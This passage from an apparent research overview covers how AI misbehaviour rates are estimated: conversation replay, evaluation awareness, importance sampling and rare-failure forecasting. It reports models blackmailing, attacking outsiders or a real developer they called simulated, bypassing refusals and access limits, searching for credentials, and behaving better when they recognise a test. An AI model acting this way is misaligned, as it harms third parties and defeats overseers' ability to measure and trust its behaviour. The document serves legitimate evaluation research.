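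Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing what they wrote. Five newer models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each wrote a new final response to about 100,000 of these conversations. 95% of the resulting estimates of misbehaviour rates were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in ChatGPT. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they put the average error at 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to that in ChatGPT, although the conversations were written more than a year before the model existed.

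The public data produced the largest errors in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents. By one measure, these errors were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. That figure is hard to interpret because the same post gives an average error of only 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories. But the six categories include GPT-5.4's four most common failures. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. A model has little opportunity in such conversations to lie about a tool or claim work it has not done.

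### Constructed scenarios and the ranking of models

Challenging Prompts is a mild stress test because real users wrote the prompts and nobody invented a motive for the model to misbehave. We can therefore infer little from its record about how well constructed scenarios, such as the blackmail test, predict deployment rates. Williams and colleagues did not try to convert results from such scenarios into rates.

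A comparison by Sheahan and Carroll does include constructed scenarios, and its results are more favourable to them. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any response it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the program in which one model plays the people and tools around another. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Petri's scenarios deal with deception, resistance to oversight and other serious matters, while many of the WildChat prompts are trivial.

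Sheahan and Carroll give two possible explanations for the agreement and do not know which is correct. A model's behaviour in minor matters may reveal how it will behave in serious ones. More cautiously, Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, that affect both its scenarios and everyday chats. The second explanation seems to need fewer assumptions. Newer models also tend to do better on both measures, and this shared trend would produce much of the agreement by itself.

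Either way, the result is about how quite different models rank overall. It does not show that a particular scenario can predict the rate of a particular failure. For most of these models, nobody outside the companies that built them can see how often failures occur in deployment. The judge was also an OpenAI model, though replacing it with an older one hardly changed the ranking.

### Forecasts for newer models

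OpenAI now includes replay forecasts in its system cards, but it has not yet scored a second set as it did the one for GPT-5.4. In its July card, OpenAI says the simulation had changed too much since April for a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts. It also reports that a replay of GPT-5.5 reproduced the model's own rates with a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. Those figures measure how realistic the simulation is. A forecast for a new model can also go wrong because its users may ask for different things.

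The same card contains a new disagreement between the two methods. On Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 29% of the prompts about gore, up from 20% for GPT-5.5, and its score on sexual content hardly changed. In the simulation, the only significant changes in disallowed content were a 40% rise in sexual content and a similar fall in harmful responses about mental health. If the pattern from earlier releases holds, the simulation is more likely to match what happens in deployment.

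Replay is harder for agents that write code, because the response depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools' replies, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. Williams and colleagues gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With these aids, the judge picked the simulated transcript 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. The conversations came from OpenAI's own staff, whose work may not resemble a customer's.

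This kind of replay has been roughly checked against actual use once. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real sessions, it found increases similar in size to those predicted.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows a comparison of stress-test and replay results for the next model. Three of the stress tests check whether a model respects restrictions while it works, and the table gives their results at the highest reasoning setting. The last row comes from a replay of 54,218 coding tasks.

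| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic refusal of a command | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Severe misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better than its predecessor on all four measures, so the stress tests and the replay rank the two models in the same order here. But two of the stress tests suggest that the problem has vanished, while the replay suggests that it has roughly halved, from 73 severe cases to 34. Even the replay may overstate the improvement, because Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. One kind of misbehaviour also became more common, with Astra searching for passwords and other credentials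 more often than its predecessor did.

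## Do models behave differently because they recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. It can affect the model's behaviour in a test, but it is mostly absent in deployment, where nearly every conversation is real. It can hide a failure if the model behaves well because it treats the situation as a test. It can also cause a failure if the model plays along with an obviously fictional scenario or proceeds as though its actions had no consequences.

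Suppose a model recognises a certain test in a share *r* of runs. It misbehaves with probability *a* in those runs and with probability *u* in the rest. The misbehaviour rate in the test is then

$$t = r\,a + (1-r)\,u.$$

Suppose a model recognises the test in 90% of runs and misbehaves in 1% of all runs. If it never misbehaves when it recognises the test, it misbehaves in 10% of the other runs, and that is also its rate in deployment when the same situation arises and the model takes it to be real. If it misbehaves only when it recognises the test, that rate is zero. Both cases fit the test result, so a tester needs to know how often the model recognises the test and how that changes its behaviour.

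### Recognition, stated awareness and metagaming

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also searched the reasoning for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody might grade, reward or monitor the model. An agent at the furniture shop that decides not to invent a refund because a supervisor might read the log is metagaming, even if it is sure the customer is real.

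| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (a mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

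Across these and two other groups of tests, GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests. Its classifications seem to have depended mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. A model that misbehaved only when it classified a conversation as real could therefore misbehave in about 95% of real conversations and almost never in a test.

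But a model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every AIME transcript but seldom reasoned about grading while it solved the problems. The 26.8% rate for scheming tests comes mostly from one of the 15 tests, about sabotaging a safety evaluation. That test supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.2 stated its awareness in 43.7% of them. Its pooled rate on the other 14 tests was below 2%, and on eight of those it never mentioned an alignment test.

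A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who counted only disclosures would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths.

Asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test is more likely to overstate than understate what it notices unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats the result as an upper bound, provided that the model answers honestly. In that study, 12 models classified 746 transcripts from tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest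 model from each of three companies did best. By the same measure, GPT-5.2 would score about 97% on OpenAI's transcripts, so the result depends heavily on which tests and conversations the researchers use.

### How metagaming develops in training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) investigated how this reasoning arose in o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. During trial-and-error training meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it stated that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Metagaming also increased on tests of ability. A likely reason is that working out how a task will be graded helps a model earn rewards on many kinds of task.

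Incentives also affected how much o3 reasoned about the evaluation. In one version of a test, o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment, and in another, that a low score would. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform.

More metagaming does not reliably mean better behaviour. In the high-score test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs between the end of that training stage and o3's release, while misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the second result was a success for safety training or o3 had learned not to write down its reasoning about graders.

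Metagaming can also cause trouble in deployment. A model that behaves well only because it expects somebody to check may behave worse for a customer whose contract forbids keeping logs. An ordinary alignment test would miss this if the model expected monitoring throughout the test.

### Changing awareness without changing the test

In one experiment from its 2025 blackmail study, Anthropic told Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test. Willison quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 was far more likely to blackmail someone in the runs where it called the situation real.

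This is only a correlation, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote. Whatever led the model to call the story real in some runs may also have made it more likely to blackmail. To show that awareness of a test changes behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

One way to test this is to edit a model's reasoning, adding or removing statements that it is being tested. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, a 2025 study by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with OpenAI's models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the edits changed how often the models acted covertly. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), removing the statements reliably increased misbehaviour. In these tests, then,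 the models had misbehaved less because they recognised that they were being tested.

The effect does not appear everywhere. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most a small effect on their answers. Those models may make less use of such statements, or the edits may have changed the words without changing whether the model recognised the test. A model can still recognise a test from its format after somebody deletes the sentence saying so.

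Researchers can also change a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They first record the activations for test-like and ordinary prompts and use the difference to find a direction associated with tests. They then add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this method, called steering, to six models.

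*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Steering made the model worse at telling tests from real use and raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points across 200 prompts. Random changes of the same size barely affected the model's ability to recognise tests and lowered the success rate by 2.5 points. General disruption is therefore unlikely to have caused the effect, although the steering made the model slightly less accurate at other tasks.

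In another experiment, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how they then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Because they had trained the difference into the model, they knew how it should behave if the correction worked. A difference that arose by accident might be harder to remove.

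These results don't provide a standard correction for test scores. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering awareness had effects of different sizes, and even opposite directions, in different models. Behaviour also depends on which kind of test a model thinks it has recognised. A model may answer a dangerous question if it treats the question as a test of knowledge, but refuse if it treats it as a safety test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links reasoning about a test of capabilities to greater compliance with requests, and argues that suppressing all awareness is a poor target.

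### When a model says its targets are simulated

Anthropic acknowledged that its blackmail scenario might have encouraged the model to play along. The prompts put many important facts next to each other, so the affair and the coming shutdown may have looked like the set-up for a plot. The passage Willison quotes compares this to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown early in a play should later go off.

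Newer tests give agents longer tasks and more ordinary reasons to break the rules. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises at the UK AI Security Institute. In each exercise, the agent had a target it was allowed to attack, but earlier attempts to break in had failed. The researchers checked whether the agent would instead attack outsiders by slipping malicious code into software those outsiders maintained. They switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks.

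The researchers distinguish recognising an alignment test, which may suppress misbehaviour, from recognising a simulation, which may encourage it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tools' results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Called its tool results fabricated |
|---|---|---|
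| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Astra's result is the hardest to apply to real use, because the model might have been more careful if it had believed the outsiders were real. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) say that Astra's awareness that it was in a simulation may have caused some of its attacks. Unclear instructions also contributed. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave, the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Unauthorised actions against outsiders then fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of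 49.

Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so much more often, and they rarely or never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, said in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models could have learned to evade detection. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

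A model may also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with access to the real internet, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software developer who had nothing to do with the test, and described him as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the episode without internet access and edited the model's notes to include more evidence that the developer was real. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 generally said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

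The model's arguments for treating the developer as simulated were often poor. One was that his project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many real developers' projects do too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated and the attack could continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task.

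If they are right, a model may say its surroundings are simulated because saying so allows it to continue, whether or not it has recognised a test. A tester therefore shouldn't dismiss a failure just because the model mentioned a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such failures as important evidence of poor alignment.

### Making tests harder to recognise

The easiest remedy is to exclude transcripts in which the model mentions a test. Anthropic did this when choosing its main examples for the 2026 follow-up to the blackmail study, but acknowledged that it was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that models can recognise a test without saying so.

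A more demanding remedy is to improve the simulation. Souly and colleagues used a model to simulate the outside world and gave it simple programs for calculations it tended to get wrong. They also told it to replace any reply in which the tested model had found a mistake, and gave it extra turns to do so. Astra still called its tool results fabricated in most runs.

Long tasks are hard to simulate realistically because each turn is another chance for a mistake. Full-length runs with Astra had a median of 146 turns. If one turn in 100 contained a noticeable error, independently of the others, a run of that length would have a 77% chance of containing at least one. Agents can also look for errors. Opus 5, for example, considered checking whether a simulated website's security certificate was mathematically valid.

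Replaying real conversations avoids many of these problems because real users wrote the messages. For GPT-5.2, all three measures of evaluation awareness in replay were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real ChatGPT traffic. But on coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test about 13 times as often in replay as in the original traffic. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of Astra's alignment results.

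A model might recognise a replayed conversation as a test because it still contains replies from an older model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that models from different companies leave recognisable traces in transcripts, and every model that judged the transcripts rated those from Claude models as more like real use. Rewriting as many as the last nine messages did not remove these traces. The experiment shows that generating a new final reply leaves the old model's style in the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't show that models detect the change of author during replay.

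Tests of coding agents also need believable tools. Williams and colleagues gave their simulator the original conversation, the code, records of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. With this help, the judge, GPT-5.4, took the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. Without any help, the rate was just 11.6%.

This is good evidence that simulated tools can be realistic, but the judge only read finished sessions, while an agent working inside a session can run its own checks. A newer model may also notice signs that GPT-5.4 missed. The researchers spent eight rounds improving the instructions for the simulator and the judge, and the result may not carry over to other kinds of work.

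Developers could instead try to train a model not to recognise tests, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalising reasoning about being tested may only teach the model to hide it. Steering avoids this problem but requires access to the model's activations, which outside testers usually don't have for commercial models.

### Realistic tests of rare situations

Even if no model could distinguish a test from real use, the test would measure only *f(s)*, not how common the tested situation is. Making the blackmail scenario more convincing, for example, would not show how often an agent about to be replaced discovers an affair.

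Some rare real situations may also look like tests. An agent that discovered a manager's affair just before its shutdown might well suspect a set-up, even in a real company. Mythos 5 described a real developer as simulated, and Astra's reasoning occasionally mentioned a possible test in OpenAI's real coding traffic. In such situations, suspicion is one of the causes of behaviour in deployment, so a realistic test should reproduce that suspicion.

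Suppose an agent attacks outsiders in 30% of the exercises it takes to be simulated and in none of those it takes to be real. If half the real exercises look simulated to it, it will attack in 15% of them. It would also attack in 15% of the exercises in a faithful copy, but if testers revised the copy until the agent always took it to be real, the agent would never attack.

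## Can stressed results be converted into rates for ordinary use?

Testers can convert stressed results into a failure rate for ordinary use if they know how often each test situation occurs there. The standard method is importance sampling, in which testers draw hard cases more often than they occur in ordinary use, then multiply each result by the situation's probability in ordinary use divided by its probability in the test.

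Let *d(s)* be, as before, the share of ordinary use that situation *s* makes up, and let *g(s)* be its share of the test. After *n* runs, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d(s_i)}{g(s_i)}\,y_i,$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the situation in run *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not. If testers repeated the whole test many times, their estimates would average out at the true rate. This works for any test mix that includes every situation in which ordinary failures occur.

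Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time in a stressed situation that arises once in 100,000 turns, and 0.2% of the time in all other turns. A tester runs 1,000 turns of each kind and sees 300 failures in the first group and 2 in the second. The raw failure rate is 15.1%. But each stressed turn has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, and each ordinary turn has a weight of about 2, so

$$\hat p \approx \frac{300\times 0.00002 + 2\times 2}{2{,}000}\approx 0.0020,$$

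or about 200 failures per 100,000 turns. The stressed situation accounts for 0.3 of them.

The stressed runs barely improved this estimate. It is based on two failures in 1,000 ordinary turns, so the true figure could be between about 24 and 720 per 100,000. If the tester wanted only the overall rate, using all 2,000 runs for ordinary turns would have been better. The stressed runs matter if the failure they produce is much more harmful than the others. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, it accounts for about 60% of the expected harm, despite being so rare.

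Importance sampling saves the most tests when hard cases cause a large share of the failures in ordinary use. At the furniture shop, timeouts occur in 0.2% of conversations but cause 80% of the false refund confirmations. Suppose the shop skips conversations without a refund request and tests 2,200 timeouts and 7,800 requests with a working tool. It should expect about 220 failures in the first group and 4 in the second. Weighting each group by its share of ordinary conversations gives the correct rate of 25 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 3. With 10,000 conversations drawn at random, the standard error would be 16, and the shop would need about 300,000 conversations to reduce it to 3.

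### Lane changes and crashes

The method has its best record in automated driving, where researchers can measure how people ordinarily drive. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, studied what happens when a human driver cuts in front of an automated car. They took 403,581 lane changes that instrumented cars had recorded on public roads and used those in which the gap was closing to model the speed of the car cutting in, the size of the gap, and the time left before a collision if neither car changed speed. These models supplied *d(s)*. They then simulated dangerous lane changes more often than they occur and weighted the results.

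The ideal test would include only the lane changes that end in a crash, in the same proportions as in ordinary driving. Every weight would then equal the crash rate, so one run would be enough to find it. Building this test requires already knowing the crash rate, but the cross-entropy method approximates it in rounds. The tester simulates a batch of cases, identifies those that ended in a crash, shifts the test mix towards similar cases, and repeats.

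The table shows how far the simulated car had to drive for 80% confidence that the estimated rate was within 20% of the true rate. A conflict means the car came too close to the one cutting in, and injuries range from moderate to fatal.

| Event | Ordinary driving needed | Accelerated simulation needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | about 2,800 |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | about 11,700 |
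| Injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | about 18,600 |

Importance sampling produced only part of these speed-ups. For conflicts, it cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest came from leaving out the uneventful driving between lane changes, which happened about once every 7.6 miles.

As a check, Zhao and colleagues also simulated lane changes at their ordinary frequencies, and the two estimates of the conflict rate converged. This supports the weighting, but both simulations used the same models of the drivers and the car. The simulated automatic braking system approximated one in a 2011 Volvo, and the researchers caution that it may not represent the real system well.

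Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, extended the method to continuous traffic. They trained simulated cars to make dangerous moves near the test vehicle at selected moments and otherwise drive like ordinary motorists. With these cars around it on a two-lane highway, the test vehicle crashed in about 3.2 of every 1,000 400-metre trips. In ordinary simulated traffic, it crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million trips, or about 20,000 times less often.

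After weighting, the two crash rates agreed to within the precision of the test, as did the mix of crash types and the severity of the crashes. The comparison could not have detected a small error, because the 234 million trips simulated in ordinary traffic would have produced only about 37 crashes at that rate. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, the researchers needed an average of 91,000 trips in the dangerous traffic and 190 million in ordinary traffic, about 2,100 times as many. At a simulated roundabout, ordinary traffic required 2,370 times as many trips. The same dangerous traffic, without further training, also gave an accurate estimate for a second automated vehicle, about 1,000 times faster than ordinary traffic would have.

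Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic, so the test still relied on a model of how other people drive.

### The most likely path to failure

Adaptive stress testing has the narrower aim of finding the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. A program searches for this sequence by trial and error, using a model of how probable each event is. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how researchers used the method while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near-collisions and gave the results to the development team.

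*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied a similar search to software that predicts an aircraft's path. The search found more failures than random simulation or the cross-entropy method, and those failures were more severe and relatively more likely.

A developer can use the search to decide which failure to fix first, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because many unlikely paths can together be more probable than the most likely one. The automated prompt searches described earlier ignore probability. A search that penalised improbable inputs would find more relevant failures, provided that someone could estimate how probable an input is.

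### Language tasks with a known mix

Speed, gap and time to collision describe a lane change better than any three numbers describe a conversation. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by choosing a task for which they define the mix of inputs themselves. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used nine templates for school maths problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in their names and numbers. In the mix that represented ordinary use, every version was equally likely.

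A few values in the problem templates caused most of the failures. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values, tested them more often, and weighted the results. This reduced the number of model runs needed by a factor of 156 in the best case, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. For a Qwen maths model on another template, the factor was only 3.7 when each answer was chosen by a vote across four attempts, and 16 with 16 attempts. More attempts gave a larger reduction because voting removes random mistakes and leaves the systematic ones.

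On that second template, two models had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that a test of a few hundred problems would miss. But the researchers left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures for a reliable estimate, so the results show only that the method works for rare failures that can still be found.

### Forecasting the worst query

A different problem is that a developer may test 1,000 queries and then receive millions of similar ones after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to forecast how likely the worst of those later queries would be to cause a failure.

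The first step is to estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query will produce the behaviour being tested for. For example, a tester can send the same query 10,000 times and count the failures.

They then convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

and look at the ten highest scores. For each, they calculate *S(ψ)*, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line:

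$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. A straight line is a reasonable choice because extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, shows that the upper tails of many distributions take this form.

Finally, they extend the line. The worst of *n* queries should have roughly the score that one query in *n* reaches, so they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

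$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the line passes through an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> for the worst of 100 queries and 10<sup>−4</sup> for the worst of 1,000. The size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and on the fitted line it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test did so more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

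### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had one Claude model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability that a model would respond with one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of responses. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000.

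The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error across the wider set was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the forecasts outside that factor-of-ten range were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses may not matter, since some of the probabilities were so small that even a thousandfold error would leave the event practically impossible. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

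In a smaller experiment closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term from the instructions. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold. The researchers also tested how often different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) led a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When no test prompt had made such an answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

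All of these results depend on the test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. In the experiments they did, because the researchers divided a single pool of generated queries into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set. The method therefore predicts only how a system will handle more queries of the same kind. If the furniture shop tests 1,000 questions about late deliveries, it may be able to forecast the worst of a million such questions, but it will learn nothing about what happens when a customer first pastes in an email containing hidden instructions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the study, compares the method to estimating the temperature deep in a lake from measurements near the surface, but those measurements may be of little use for a different lake.

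A worst-query forecast is also not a prevalence. It describes one query out of many, while prevalence is an average over all of them. Jones and colleagues come closer to prevalence with what they call aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* queries receives one response:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts of aggregate risk based on 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about 20-fold.

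### Cheaper estimates of rare responses

Measuring thousands of small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why a few samples are not enough. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

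They reduced the number of samples needed by applying importance sampling to the responses instead of the queries. They steered the model's activations towards harmful answers, sampled from this altered model, and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The researchers say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They also report some probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 ordinary samples could not confirm.

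Small changes in wording had large effects. For one question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 0.00000013. It was 0.28, about two million times as high, for the worst of 25 rewordings, none of which used a trick to get around the model's safety training. A developer who measures this probability precisely for one wording may therefore know very little about how the model will respond when the next person words the question differently.

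Angell and colleagues used the estimates from 30% of their reworded queries to accurately forecast the worst-query risk for the other 70%. But they split the queries at random, so rewordings of the same question almost certainly appeared in both groups. Forecasting the results for entirely new questions would be a harder test. The researchers say that an extremely valuable next step would be to model ordinary users' safe prompts and estimate failure rates for those.

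Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a method closer to an engineer's accelerated test. They blend the next-token scores of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, creating a series of models that range from unsafe to safe. They measure how often the less safe blends comply with a harmful request, plot the logarithm of that rate against the blend, and extend a straight line to the original model to estimate its rate.

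Here the blend is the stress, and the line converts stressed results into ordinary rates, as the Arrhenius relationship does for heat. Pernice and Aranguri found the straight line by observation and warn that it may not hold elsewhere. It also shares the Arrhenius relationship's weakness, in that it could give the wrong rate if the blended models comply for a different reason from the original.

The 30-fold saving also applies to a narrower task than estimating rates accurately. The researchers took requests that Qwen never complied with in 100 attempts, and tested how well each method could separate those it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never did. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many responses. It also beat importance sampling, but the version they tested sampled directly from the fully unsafe model, without the tuning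 that Angell and colleagues used to keep the two models similar.

Both methods require access to a model's internals or token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's responses and estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. To estimate how often prompts cause extremely long answers, for example, a tester might find the length that a tenth of answers exceed, generate more prompts like the ones that produced those longer answers, and repeat the process with the new answers. If, after three such stages, 40% of the new answers are long enough to count as extreme, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000.

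Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models this way, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. They generated the prompts by using another model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into tokens, and the estimates varied substantially when they changed that other model. The conversion is sound, but the resulting probabilities apply to an artificial mix of prompts. The researchers say these probabilities are not estimates of prevalence in deployment.

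In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), the non-profit research lab Transluce sought more natural inputs by training AI agents to write realistic prompts that elicit a specified behaviour from open-weight models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5. It also proposed a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses show the behaviour. A lower bound can prove that a behaviour is not negligible for the prompts in question, but not that it is rare.

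### When conversion fails

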